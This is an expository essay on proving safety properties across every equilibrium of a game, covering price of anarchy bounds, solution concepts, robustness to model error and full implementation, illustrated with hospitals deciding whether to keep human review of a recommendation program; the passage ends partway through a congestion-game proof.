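# Proving safety for every equilibrium: price of anarchy bounds, full and robust implementation, and their use in safety proofs

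## Why prove something for every equilibrium rather than for the expected one?

Game theory mathematically studies situations in which what one party gains depends on what others do. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use equilibria to predict how markets, road networks and groups of software agents will behave. Many games have several equilibria, and some can be safe while others are not. Someone who has to show that a system is safe can predict which equilibrium will occur and prove the system safe there, or try to prove it safe in all of them. A proof for all of them is harder to get, and sometimes impossible because one of the equilibria is unsafe, but it doesn't depend on predicting the right equilibrium.

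### Two hospitals and a human check

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each use a program that recommends treatments. Each hospital decides whether to keep (K) or drop (D) a human check, in which a clinician reviews the recommendations before anyone acts on them. A hospital that drops the check gets a payoff of 2 whatever the other does. A hospital that keeps it gets 3 if the other also keeps it (say they split the cost of training reviewers) and 0 if the other drops it.

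| A's payoff, B's payoff | B keeps | B drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A drops** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a complete game, with the hospitals as players, K and D as their strategies, and the numbers as their payoffs. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B keeps, A's best response is to keep, since 3 is more than 2. If B drops, A's best response is to drop, since 2 is more than 0. The same holds for B, so "both keep" and "both drop" are both equilibria. One hospital keeping the check alone is not an equilibrium, because that hospital gets 0 and could get 2 by dropping.

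There is one more equilibrium, in which the hospitals randomise. A probability distribution over strategies is called a mixed strategy, and it can also represent the other side's uncertainty about what a player will do. Suppose B keeps its check with probability q. Keeping then gives A 3q on average and dropping gives 2, so A is indifferent only when 3q = 2, or q = 2/3. If each hospital keeps its check with probability 2/3, neither can gain by doing anything else. Both then drop their checks with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

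A safety property is a condition that no outcome may violate. For example, "at least one hospital keeps its check" holds when both hospitals keep their checks, fails when both drop them, and fails one time in nine in the mixed equilibrium. If an analyst expects both hospitals to keep their checks and proves the property only for that case, the proof can be correct but not apply to what the hospitals actually do.

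In the "both drop" equilibrium, each hospital is doing the best it can given what the other does, but the patients, who bear the risk, are not players in the game. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives the cartel as an example of the same problem, since a cartel is stable but harms the public.

Some games don't have this problem, at least for payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, one player's gain is the other's loss. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, derives from von Neumann's minimax theorem that each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, so finding one equilibrium is enough to know the payoffs in all of them. The hospitals, however, have partly common interests, and their equilibria give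 them either 3 each or 2 each.

### What decides which equilibrium occurs

Equilibrium selection is whatever determines which of several equilibria occurs, such as history, habit or an announcement. The payoff table does not settle it, and two standard criteria for guessing it disagree here. "Both keep" is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone does better there than in any other equilibrium. "Both drop" is risk-dominant, which in a game like this means that dropping is the better bet for a player with no idea what the other will do. A hospital that thinks the other equally likely to keep or drop expects 1.5 from keeping and 2 from dropping.

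John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised a procedure in 1988 that filters a game's equilibria in stages until one is left. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version as a benchmark on 1,500 games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria (equilibria in which both players use the same strategy). The procedure gave a single prediction for 1,487 of the games. Where there were several symmetric equilibria, it picked a payoff-dominant one in 328 games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. This is a sensible way to get one prediction per game to compare with people's behaviour, but I would not want a hospital's safety case to rest on it.

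The players may also be programs that learn through repeated play, in which case the training process selects the equilibrium. *DICE* (2026), on groups of language-model agents, proves that the games it studies have equilibria but notes that the games don't specify which one learning will reach. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) treats the question of which equilibrium as coming before the question of whether learning reaches one, and it proposes a training method that raises the probability of reaching a chosen equilibrium. The increase depends on a condition about how the learners' corrections line up with the target, which researchers can check in small games but cannot enforce in general. So a designer can sometimes influence which equilibrium is reached, but has far from full control.

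When we don't know which equilibrium will be selected, the cautious course is to assume the worst one, which game theorists call adversarial selection. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) objects that this forces analysts to count fully mixed equilibria, in which players may get no more than they could have guaranteed themselves against opponents bent on hurting them, and that the resulting bounds are far too pessimistic. The hospitals' mixed equilibrium is an example, since each gets 2, which it could have guaranteed by dropping the check. It is also fragile, because if A comes to think that B keeps the check with probability 0.7 rather than 2/3, A gets 2.1 by keeping it and stops randomising. There is a decent case for leaving this equilibrium out, but the safety property would still fail, because "both drop" is also an equilibrium and a small change in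 beliefs would not lead either hospital to switch.

### Systems that react to predictions about themselves

Many social systems are reflexive, meaning that their behaviour depends on what their members expect, including on published predictions and policies. In these systems, what people are told to expect can affect which equilibrium they reach. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry that predictions can change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described.

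Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. Suppose predictions and outcomes are numbers between 0 and 1, and publishing the prediction ŷ causes the outcome y = R(ŷ). A prediction is self-consistent, meaning it comes true after publication, if ŷ = R(ŷ). On a graph of R with predictions along the bottom and outcomes up the side, these predictions lie on the diagonal. If R is continuous, its curve runs from the left edge of the graph to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at least one public prediction is self-consistent.

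The argument shows that at least one forecast would come true if published, but there may be more. An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times, and each crossing is such a forecast. In the hospital illustration, suppose a regulator publishes the probability that each hospital will keep its check, and the hospitals believe it. Both keep their checks if the figure is above 2/3 and drop them if it is below. A forecaster could therefore publish either "both will keep" or "both will drop" and be right every time.

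*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the 1954 papers established only that an accurate public prediction is possible. It connects this reasoning to the "sunspot" equilibria that economists described in the 1980s, in which people coordinate on a signal that has no bearing on the economy because each expects the others to do so. The paper also reports the complaint that real reactions are often discontinuous. The hospitals' reaction is discontinuous, with a jump at 2/3, but they still have several self-fulfilling forecasts.

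Policies raise the same difficulty as forecasts. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas criticised economists for estimating people's behaviour from past data and then simulating a new policy with those estimates held fixed. People choose their behaviour in response to the policy they live under, so they will change it when the policy changes. This objection, the Lucas critique, means that evaluating a new policy requires a model of how people will respond to it. If people also respond to one another, that model is a game, and it can have several equilibria. An analyst could not tell from ten years of records in which both hospitals kept their checks what they will do under a different rule, or even that "both drop" was an equilibrium all along.

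### "Some equilibrium is safe" and "every equilibrium is safe"

Write E for the set of equilibria of a model, φ for the safety property and e* for the equilibrium that will occur. Two claims are easy to confuse:

- *Some equilibrium is safe*: there is an e in E for which φ holds.
- *Every equilibrium is safe*: φ holds for all e in E.

If selection is unknown, the analyst knows only that e* belongs to E. The "every" claim implies that φ holds at e*, but the "some" claim does not, unless E has only one member or somebody controls which member occurs. The argument for proving things about every equilibrium rests entirely on this ignorance, so it weakens as one learns more about selection.

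The size of the gap between the two claims depends on the numbers in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers race to build a technology in a game similar to the hospital game. We can restrict the strategies to "always safe" and "always unsafe", and let p be the probability that an unsafe developer ends up with nothing. Two safe developers get 59 each. An unsafe developer gets 121.6(1 − p) against a safe rival and 68(1 − p) against an unsafe one, and a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets 5.4. So "both safe" is an equilibrium when p is at least about 0.515 (59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p)), and "both unsafe" is an equilibrium when p is at most about 0.921 (68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4).

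| Risk p | Equilibria without randomising | Is some equilibrium safe? | Is every equilibrium safe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.515 | both unsafe | no | no |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | both safe; both unsafe | yes | no |
| above 0.921 | both safe | yes | yes |

A table like this describes an equilibrium correspondence, a set-valued function that maps a model's parameters to the set of all its equilibria. An analyst who needs only some equilibrium to be safe would approve the race at a risk of 0.6, but one who needs every equilibrium to be safe would wait until the risk was so high that recklessness was no longer worthwhile even against a reckless rival. The thresholds come from a stylised model with most of its strategies left out, so I would put no weight on their values.

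*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction formal by defining rational verification for systems of software agents. Ordinary verification checks whether a property φ holds on some or all of the runs a system could produce. Rational verification considers only the runs that could arise when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and checks whether φ holds on some or all of those. The paper also covers synthesis, in which the designer looks for one strategy per agent such that the strategies together form an equilibrium and satisfy φ. One such equilibrium is enough if the designer can install the strategies, because the designer then knows which equilibrium the agents will play. Installing strategies is harder when the agents are hospitals. A regulator can announce "both keep", but a hospital that puts the chance of the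 other's compliance below 2/3 will still drop its check.

A proof of the "every" claim can also guarantee less than it seems to. If E is empty, the claim is trivially true, so we also need to prove that an equilibrium exists. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, but without randomising there may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors. The claim also doesn't cover people who have not settled into an equilibrium, which is one reason to consider wider sets, such as correlated equilibria and rationalizable behaviour. Finally, the property we prove must be the one we care about. "Each hospital gets at least 2" holds in all three equilibria of the hospital game, but it doesn't show that patients are safe.

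### Who already proves "every" claims

The best-known results of this kind concern the price of anarchy, the cost of a game's worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible outcome. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) explains that an upper bound on this ratio is appealing because it applies to every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict a single outcome. When a game is described by payoffs, the worst equilibrium's total payoff is compared with the best possible total. The two hospitals can earn at most 6 between them and earn at least 4 in every equilibrium, so every equilibrium achieves at least two thirds of the best total. This guarantee holds even if nobody checks the adviser. The bound becomes a safety result only if the total includes the harm to patients.

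Economists also design rules to change the game, instead of bounding how bad its equilibria can be. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what people may report or do and what happens as a result. Much of the theory rests on the revelation principle, which says that any equilibrium of any mechanism can be reproduced by an equilibrium in which people report their private information truthfully. But a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have worse ones, and people may play one of those, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, notes. Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to this problem in 1977. His prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), defines the aim of implementation theory as finding a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes coincide with the desirable ones, which rules out bad equilibria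 as well as supplying a good one. Economists call this full implementation, as opposed to partial implementation, which requires only that some equilibrium be good.

In rational verification, the computational branch of this work, Gutierrez and colleagues built EVE, a tool that takes a model of the agents and their goals and checks whether a property holds in some or every equilibrium. Set-valued analysis, a branch of mathematics, includes results on how sets such as E change as parameters change. In machine learning, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present conditions under which a predictive model that influences its own data has exactly one stable version, so a property that holds for some stable version holds for every one. All of this work predates the current interest in "guaranteed safe AI", the programme of proving that an AI system meets a formal safety specification, and most of it concerns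 costs, welfare or logical goals rather than harm.

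## Which outcomes must the guarantee cover, and how does that set move?

To prove something about every equilibrium, an analyst must first choose a solution concept, the rule that determines which behaviours in a game count as possible. A more permissive rule leaves more outcomes to check but lets the proof assume less about the players. The set of possible outcomes also depends on the model's parameters, such as the hospitals' payoffs. Nobody knows these exactly, so the analyst also needs to know how far the set can shift when they are slightly wrong.

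### Four kinds of equilibrium, each wider than the last

Roughgarden distinguishes four solution concepts with one small game. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5. A player's cost is the number of players on its resource, including itself.

In a pure Nash equilibrium, no player randomises. The four players here must therefore use four different resources, each at a cost of 1. If two players shared a resource, each would have a cost of 2, and either could lower it by moving to an empty resource.

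The set of mixed Nash equilibria also includes outcomes in which players randomise independently. Suppose each player rolls a fair die to pick its resource. Each of the other three players picks the same resource with probability 1/6, so a player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2 whichever resource it uses, and no player gains by switching.

In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices can depend on a common source of randomness. Roughgarden's Barbados lectures give the example of a traffic light that picks one of two drivers at random to go. Each driver does best to obey the light if the other does. Two drivers randomising independently could not reproduce this, since they would sometimes both go or both stop. In the six-resource game, a mediator could draw at random an arrangement in which two players share a resource and the other two are alone, then privately tell each player where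 to go. Each player is in the pair half the time, so obeying costs 3/2 on average. Moving to any other resource also costs 3/2 on average, so obeying is a best response.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's recommendation. Suppose the mediator uses only arrangements on resources 0, 2 and 4 half the time, and only arrangements on 1, 3 and 5 the other half. A player who commits in advance to resource 3 has a cost of 1 in the first case and 2 on average in the second, which is no better than following the mediator. But a player told to use resource 0 knows that everyone is on an even-numbered resource, and could switch to resource 1, where the cost would be only 1. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

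Coarse correlated equilibria matter because the average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of these equilibria over many rounds. A no-regret learner does on average about as well as it would have with the best fixed action in hindsight. Players who cycle through the mediator's even and odd arrangements have no regret, although in every round the two who share a resource could each have done better by moving to an empty one.

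One short argument bounds each player's expected cost in all four sets. A player who picks a resource by rolling a die pays 3/2 in expectation whatever the others do, so at least one fixed resource costs it 3/2 or less. In a coarse correlated equilibrium no fixed resource has a lower expected cost than following the recommendation, so following it also costs at most 3/2. A bound on expected cost does not rule out safety violations, though. The property "no resource ever carries three or more players" holds in every pure equilibrium of this game, but it fails with probability 7/72, or about one in ten, in the mixed equilibrium where all four players roll dice.

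### Players who reason but may be wrong about one another

In all four sets, players best-respond to how the others actually behave, at least on average. Rationalizable behaviour drops that requirement. It consists of the choices that remain after repeatedly deleting every choice that isn't a best response to any belief about the others' remaining choices. In the six-resource game, nothing is deleted, because each resource is a best response for a player who thinks the others are elsewhere. All four players could therefore pick resource 0, each expecting to be alone there.

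| What the guarantee covers | What it assumes about the players | Highest expected cost to a player in the six-resource game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure Nash equilibria | settled, no randomising | 1 |
| Mixed Nash equilibria | settled, independent randomising | 3/2 |
| Correlated equilibria | following private recommendations is optimal | 3/2 |
| Coarse correlated equilibria | no gain from a fixed action chosen in advance | 3/2 |
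| Rationalizable behaviour | sensible, but possibly mistaken about the others | 4 |
| Any behaviour | nothing | 4 |

The rationalizable set does not contain the coarse correlated set, so the sets in the table are not all nested. Every action used in a correlated equilibrium is rationalizable, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can use actions that are not. Suppose the hospital illustration has a third option, W, which is to keep the check and also fill in a pointless form. W affects the other hospital exactly as keeping does, but it always pays 0.1 less than keeping, so no belief justifies choosing it. Now suppose both hospitals choose W together half the time and drop the check together the other half. Each gets (2.9 + 2)/2 = 2.45 on average. Committing to drop would give 2 and committing to keep would give 1.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both hospitals choose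 W half the time.

The coarse correlated set also does not contain the rationalizable one. Hospital A may keep its check because it expects B to keep its own, while B drops its check because it expects A to drop. Both choices are rationalizable, but no coarse correlated equilibrium has A keeping and B dropping every time. A guarantee meant for both careful reasoners and crude learners therefore must cover both sets.

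When a game unfolds over time, players can also revise their beliefs about one another as they watch. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) studies a version of rationalizability for such games that assumes only that players are rational and that they commonly believe this at the start. Wang asks which of the resulting predictions still hold when players are uncertain about payoffs and about one another's beliefs.

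### Players who may know more than the analyst thinks

So far the players have known the payoffs. Often they don't, and the analyst doesn't know how much they know. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, split these situations into a basic game (actions, payoffs, and prior probabilities for the unknown facts) and an information structure (the signals that players receive). The Bayes correlated equilibria are all the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when players receive those signals and possibly others.

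A variation on the hospital illustration, with only one hospital, shows why an analyst might want this. The hospital's payoff is 1 if it keeps the check. If it drops the check, its payoff is 1.8 when the program is sound and 0 when it is faulty, and sound and faulty programs are equally likely. A hospital that learns nothing keeps the check, because dropping it yields only 0.9 on average. A hospital that learns the truth drops the check only when the program is sound, so in both cases a faulty program never runs unchecked.

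If the hospital has an imperfect test that passes every sound program and 80% of faulty ones, a program that passes is sound with probability 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Dropping the check after a pass is then worth 1.8 × 5/9 = 1, the same as keeping it, so the hospital may drop the check after every pass. In that case a faulty program runs unchecked 40% of the time, which is the highest figure under any information structure. An analyst who considered only the cases where the hospital knows nothing or knows everything would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

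*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) describes a designer who chooses what the players learn. In a safety proof, this designer is hostile and picks the signals that lead to the worst outcome. Bergemann and Morris prove in the 2016 paper that giving players more information shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria, because players must respond sensibly to the information they are known to have. If a regulator ensures that the hospital learns of every fault before it decides, the 40% outcome leaves the set. Disclosure rules can therefore reduce the outcomes a proof must cover. The theory of robust implementation addresses a further problem, uncertainty about what players believe about one another's beliefs.

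### Players who may do anything

The widest guarantee holds whatever the other agents do. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) studies what one software agent can secure for itself without relying on the others to be rational. The agent's safety-level strategy maximises its worst-case expected payoff, which Tennenholtz compares with the agent's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

In his simplest example, two agents each send a message over one of two lines. The fast line is worth X to an agent that has it to itself, and the slow line is worth αX, with α between 0.5 and 1. Sharing a line halves its value. With α = 0.8, each agent in the mixed equilibrium chooses the fast line with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2X/3. The safety-level strategy chooses the fast line with probability 4/9 and has the same expected payoff whichever line the other agent picks. An agent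 can therefore ignore the other's reasoning and still do as well as in the mixed equilibrium, although it would get more in either of the two equilibria where the agents use different lines.

The guarantee does not always match the equilibrium payoff. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the agent can guarantee only 50, against 52 in the sole equilibrium. With two lines, α in the same range and very many agents, the guarantee is at least 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. In a first-price auction with uniformly distributed valuations, it can fall to about 1/e (37%) of that payoff. These results cover one agent's own payoff, which may have little to do with anyone else's safety. In the original hospital game, dropping the check is a hospital's safety-level strategy because only that choice guarantees it a payoff of 2. If both hospitals drop the check, they end up in the equilibrium that is worst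 for patients.

A property like "at least one hospital keeps its check" holds under every possible behaviour only if the hospitals cannot break it, for example because the program does not release a recommendation until a clinician signs it. Where engineers can build in such a constraint, the analyst needs no game theory. Equilibrium guarantees are for the remaining cases, where safety depends on what people choose.

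### What a larger set buys and what it costs

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A property proved for all coarse correlated equilibria therefore holds for the other two kinds as well, and the analyst doesn't need to know which kind the players reach. If some coarse correlated equilibrium violates the property, the system may still be safe, since the violations may all lie outside the smaller sets, at outcomes the players never reach.

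Larger sets can also be much easier to search. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the solutions of a list of linear inequalities. Roughgarden notes that a computer can therefore find the worst value of any linear quantity over them in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. No comparably fast method is known for Nash equilibria in general. But the number of outcomes doubles with each added player who has two options, so twenty such hospitals have about a million possible outcomes.

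Suppose patients who transfer between two hospitals, A and B, are at risk when the hospitals have different policies, and we want to prove that the policies differ less than half the time. Let a be the probability that both hospitals keep the check, b that only A keeps it, c that only B keeps it, and d that both drop it.

- When a correlated equilibrium tells A to keep, keeping must be worth at least the 2 that A gets by dropping, so 3a ≥ 2(a + b), or a ≥ 2b. For B, the same reasoning gives a ≥ 2c.
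- When it tells A to drop, dropping must be at least as good as keeping, so 2(c + d) ≥ 3c, or 2d ≥ c. For B, 2d ≥ b.
- Adding within each pair gives a ≥ b + c and 4d ≥ b + c. The four probabilities sum to 1, so (b + c)(1 + 1 + 1/4) ≤ 1, and b + c ≤ 4/9.

The policies therefore differ at most 4/9 of the time in every correlated equilibrium. The proof doesn't require listing the equilibria, of which there are infinitely many. The bound is tight because the mixed Nash equilibrium reaches it (2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9). If the guarantee must cover all rationalizable behaviour, the bound rises to 100% and the proof fails.

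So how much a larger set weakens the guarantee depends on the property and on the game. A bound on the total cost of play can stay the same, because a class of proofs that use an inequality called smoothness gives one bound for all four kinds of equilibrium. But Roughgarden cites games on parallel links where the worst pure equilibrium has a total cost of 4/3 times the optimum and the worst mixed equilibrium has a strictly higher one.

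### Three meanings of "reachable"

Verification engineers usually ask whether a machine can reach a bad state. In a game with several equilibria, that question can mean at least three things, and a proof should state which meaning it uses.

The broadest reading counts every equilibrium as reachable, including the one where both hospitals randomise, without requiring an explanation of how the players got there.

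On a second reading, the guarantee must cover only the outcomes players can learn to reach, so the analyst has to name a learning rule. If each hospital plays its best response to its current estimate of the other and updates that estimate as it observes play, the hospitals in practice leave the fragile randomising equilibrium and drift to "both keep" or "both drop". If the analyst knows only that the hospitals use no-regret learning, the guarantee must again cover the whole set of coarse correlated equilibria. Guarantees over that set concern average play, so a property that must never fail has to hold in every outcome that the equilibrium distribution gives positive probability. Whether learning converges at all is a separate question.

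The narrowest guarantee covers only the outcomes reached from given initial conditions. If both hospitals begin with estimates above 2/3 and each sees the other keep its check, the estimates rise and both continue to keep their checks. A proof this narrow succeeds most often, but it depends on the starting point and on nothing disturbing the process. A staff strike that forces B to drop its check for a month could push A's estimate below 2/3, and the proof would then no longer apply.

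### Small errors in the model

If an analyst's payoff estimates are slightly wrong, the proof covers the wrong set of equilibria. The resulting error is limited if the strategy sets are compact (for choices described by finitely many numbers, this means bounded and including their own boundary) and payoffs vary continuously with strategies and parameters. A finite game whose players may randomise always meets the first condition, and it meets the second whenever its payoff table changes continuously with the parameters.

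The equilibrium correspondence, which maps parameters to the set of equilibria, is then upper hemicontinuous. Informally, a small enough change in the parameters cannot produce an equilibrium far from all the existing ones. This is because an equilibrium satisfies inequalities of the form "my payoff here is at least my payoff if I deviate". If a sequence of parameters converges, and equilibria for those parameters converge too, the inequalities hold along the sequence and therefore in the limit, so the limit is an equilibrium of the limiting game.

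This yields a margin argument. Let g be a continuous measure of danger, say the probability that both hospitals drop their checks, and suppose g stays below a limit c by some margin at every equilibrium for the estimated parameters. Then g stays below c at every equilibrium for all parameters close enough to the estimate. Otherwise, there would be parameters ever closer to the estimate, each with an equilibrium where g is at least c. By compactness, a subsequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit would be an equilibrium for the estimated parameters with g at least c, which contradicts the margin.

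The argument shows that a safe distance exists without giving its size. One way to calculate a safe distance is to check the model's approximate equilibria as well as its exact ones. If every payoff in the model is within η of the true one, then at any true equilibrium no player could gain more than 2η in the model by deviating, because the error enters once for the payoff the player gets and once for the payoff it could have had. A property that holds at every 2η-approximate equilibrium of the model therefore holds at every equilibrium of the real game. Roughgarden shows that smoothness bounds on cost worsen only gradually when they also cover approximate equilibria.

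Upper hemicontinuity does not prevent existing equilibria from vanishing after a small change in payoffs. In the hospital illustration, if the payoff from dropping the check rises from 2 to 3, "both keep" is still an equilibrium because a hospital gets 3 whether it keeps or drops. At 3.01, "both drop" is the only equilibrium. A proof that some equilibrium is safe can therefore fail because of a payoff error of 0.01.

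A proof about every equilibrium tolerates errors in the estimated payoffs better, provided it leaves a margin. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2.5 on any hospital that drops its check, which lowers the payoff from dropping to −0.5. The payoff from keeping the check is at least 0, so keeping is better by at least 0.5 whatever the other hospital does, and "both keep" is the only equilibrium. Errors of less than 0.25 in each payoff cannot change this. With a fine of 2.01, "both keep" is still the only equilibrium at the estimated payoffs, but errors of 0.005 are enough to make "both drop" an equilibrium again.

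Deliberate changes can also change the set of equilibria. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey chapter on models of competing firms over time, reports that a policy can change which equilibria exist as well as how firms behave within one. It also describes a path-following method that traces equilibria as parameters vary but may not find all of them. So the method can refute a claim about every equilibrium by finding a bad one, but it can't prove the claim.

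### When checking one equilibrium is enough

Some games are structured so that checking one equilibrium is enough. A game has strategic complements when each player gains more from a higher action the higher the others' actions are. The hospital game is an example, because keeping the check gives a hospital a payoff 1 higher than dropping it if the other hospital keeps its check, and 2 lower if the other drops it. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that in such games all rationalizable play lies between a lowest and a highest equilibrium.

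Suppose five hospitals each decide whether to keep or drop a check. Hospital 1 prefers to keep its check whatever the others do, hospital 2 if at least one other hospital keeps its own, hospital 3 if at least two others do, and hospitals 4 and 5 only if all four others do. If every hospital starts by believing that the others will drop their checks, hospital 1 still keeps its check, so hospital 2 does too, and then hospital 3. Hospitals 4 and 5 drop theirs because each can count on only three others. The lowest equilibrium is therefore the one in which only hospitals 1, 2 and 3 keep their checks. If every hospital instead starts by believing that the others will keep their checks, none wants to change, so the highest equilibrium is the one in which all five keep them.

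A monotone property is one that still holds if some players move to higher actions. "At least three hospitals keep their checks" is monotone and holds at the lowest equilibrium, so it holds for all rationalizable play, including mixed and correlated equilibria. It also holds for coarse correlated equilibria because each hospital has only two options. If hospitals had a pointless third option like W, the coarse correlated case would need a separate proof.

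The same climb helps with uncertain parameters. If everybody's gain from keeping the check rises, the climb from the bottom gets at least as far as before. So an analyst who knows only a range for each hospital's gain can compute the lowest equilibrium with every gain at its lowest value and ignore the other values.

If a property is not monotone, checking it at the lowest and highest equilibria does not show that it holds at every equilibrium. In the two-hospital game, the hospitals have the same policy at both of those equilibria, but their policies differ with probability 4/9 in the mixed equilibrium between them.

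### Using what the players have already done

Where the set of equilibrium outcomes is very wide, observed behaviour can narrow it without any guess about which equilibrium is played. *Robust predictions in dynamic policy games* (Passadore and Xandri, 2024) does this for a government that borrows from foreign lenders and is shut out for good if it defaults. The price of its bonds reflects the chance of repayment, so lenders' fears of default can be self-fulfilling. In the worst equilibrium the bonds sell for nothing, and in the best there are no self-fulfilling crises. Without further information, any price between those extremes is possible.

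But a government that has just repaid a debt must have expected repaying to be at least as good as defaulting. In their two-period example, the government either defaults and gets a sure payoff, or repays and then plays a game with investors that has a good and a bad equilibrium. Suppose the sure payoff is 2, and the government gets 3 in the good equilibrium and 0 in the bad one. If the bad equilibrium follows repayment with probability Q, repaying was worthwhile only if 3(1 − Q) ≥ 2. An observer who sees the repayment can therefore infer that Q is at most 1/3 in every equilibrium that could have led to it.

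In the full model, the cap on the probability of a crisis depends on how much the repayment hurt the government. In one calibration, a government that repaid when its income was 1.36 faces a crisis (a bond price of zero) with probability at most about 0.7. If it made the same repayment with an income of 1.16, the cap falls to about 0.55. These caps hold whatever random signal investors use to coordinate. Passadore and Xandri derive similar limits on the average and variance of prices.

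A cap of 0.7 is loose, depends on some equilibrium having produced the observed history, and changes if lenders forgive some defaults. But it is a restriction where the unconditional theory gives none, and it doesn't require choosing between equilibria.

The method also shows that a long record can add little, because in this model only the latest decision tightens the bounds. The government might have made an earlier repayment because it expected a good outcome in circumstances that never arose, so we can infer nothing from it about what comes next. In the hospital illustration, a regulator with ten years of records of kept checks should ask how much was given up to keep the checks last year.

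## How can a price of anarchy proof cover equilibria nobody has computed?

Many games have too many equilibria to list, and finding even one can take a computer impractically long. A price of anarchy proof avoids the search by considering one hypothetical change of strategy for each player and adding up the results, which bounds the total cost of every equilibrium at once.

### Two roads and a ratio of 4/3

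Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the price of anarchy in 1999, in a paper called *Worst-case Equilibria*. It compares a game's worst equilibrium with its best outcome, and for a class of games it is the highest ratio that any game in the class can have. (The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead, so it gives no guarantee about the others.)

The usual first example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, travel between two towns on either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the average journey lasts an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road, they would need an hour and the other half would need 30 minutes,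 for an average of 45 minutes. No other split does better, so the ratio of the equilibrium average to the best average is 60/45 = 4/3.

*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) notes that all equilibria have the same total cost when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. With a limited number of players, whose individual choices matter, equilibria can differ in cost, so the analyst needs a proof that holds whichever one occurs.

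### A proof in three lines

Write s for an outcome (one strategy per player), C_i(s) for player i's cost and C(s) for the total cost. Let (s*_i, s_−i) be the outcome in which player i alone switches to its strategy in s*, while everyone else stays at s. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s*,

Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would have after switching alone. If λ and μ are small, players' choices do not raise one another's costs much.

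Now let s be a pure Nash equilibrium and s* the cheapest outcome, and suppose μ is below 1.

1. C(s) = Σ C_i(s), because the total cost is the sum of the players' costs.
2. Σ C_i(s) ≤ Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i), because no player gains by switching alone.
3. Σ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s), and rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1−μ) · C(s*). Only line 2 uses the assumption that s is an equilibrium, applying it once per player to the switch to s*_i. Line 3 holds for every outcome, so an analyst can check it from the cost functions without computing the equilibria.

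The same steps give a bound of 4/3 for every road network where each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and travel times have the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative. Take a road that carries traffic x in equilibrium and y in the optimum. If each driver switched alone to their optimal route, the travel times they would face on this road would add up to (ax + b)y. Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy ≤ y² + x²/4, and therefore (ax + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + ¼(ax + b)x. Summing over the roads gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3, which Pigou's two-road network attains.

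### When each player matters, the bound is 5/2

In a congestion game, each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads in a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it. Suppose again that the costs are affine, meaning that a resource with x users has a cost of ax + b. A player who joins a road that already has z users then has a cost of a(z + 1) + b on that road, and the extra 1 makes the bound worse than 4/3.

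The proof rests on an inequality for whole numbers y and z, neither of them negative:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The inequality is obvious for y = 0. For y = 1 it rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every whole number z but fails at z = 1.5. For y of 2 or more, multiplying by 3 and subtracting the left side from the right gives a difference whose minimum, at z = 1.5y, is 2.75y² − 3y, which is positive.

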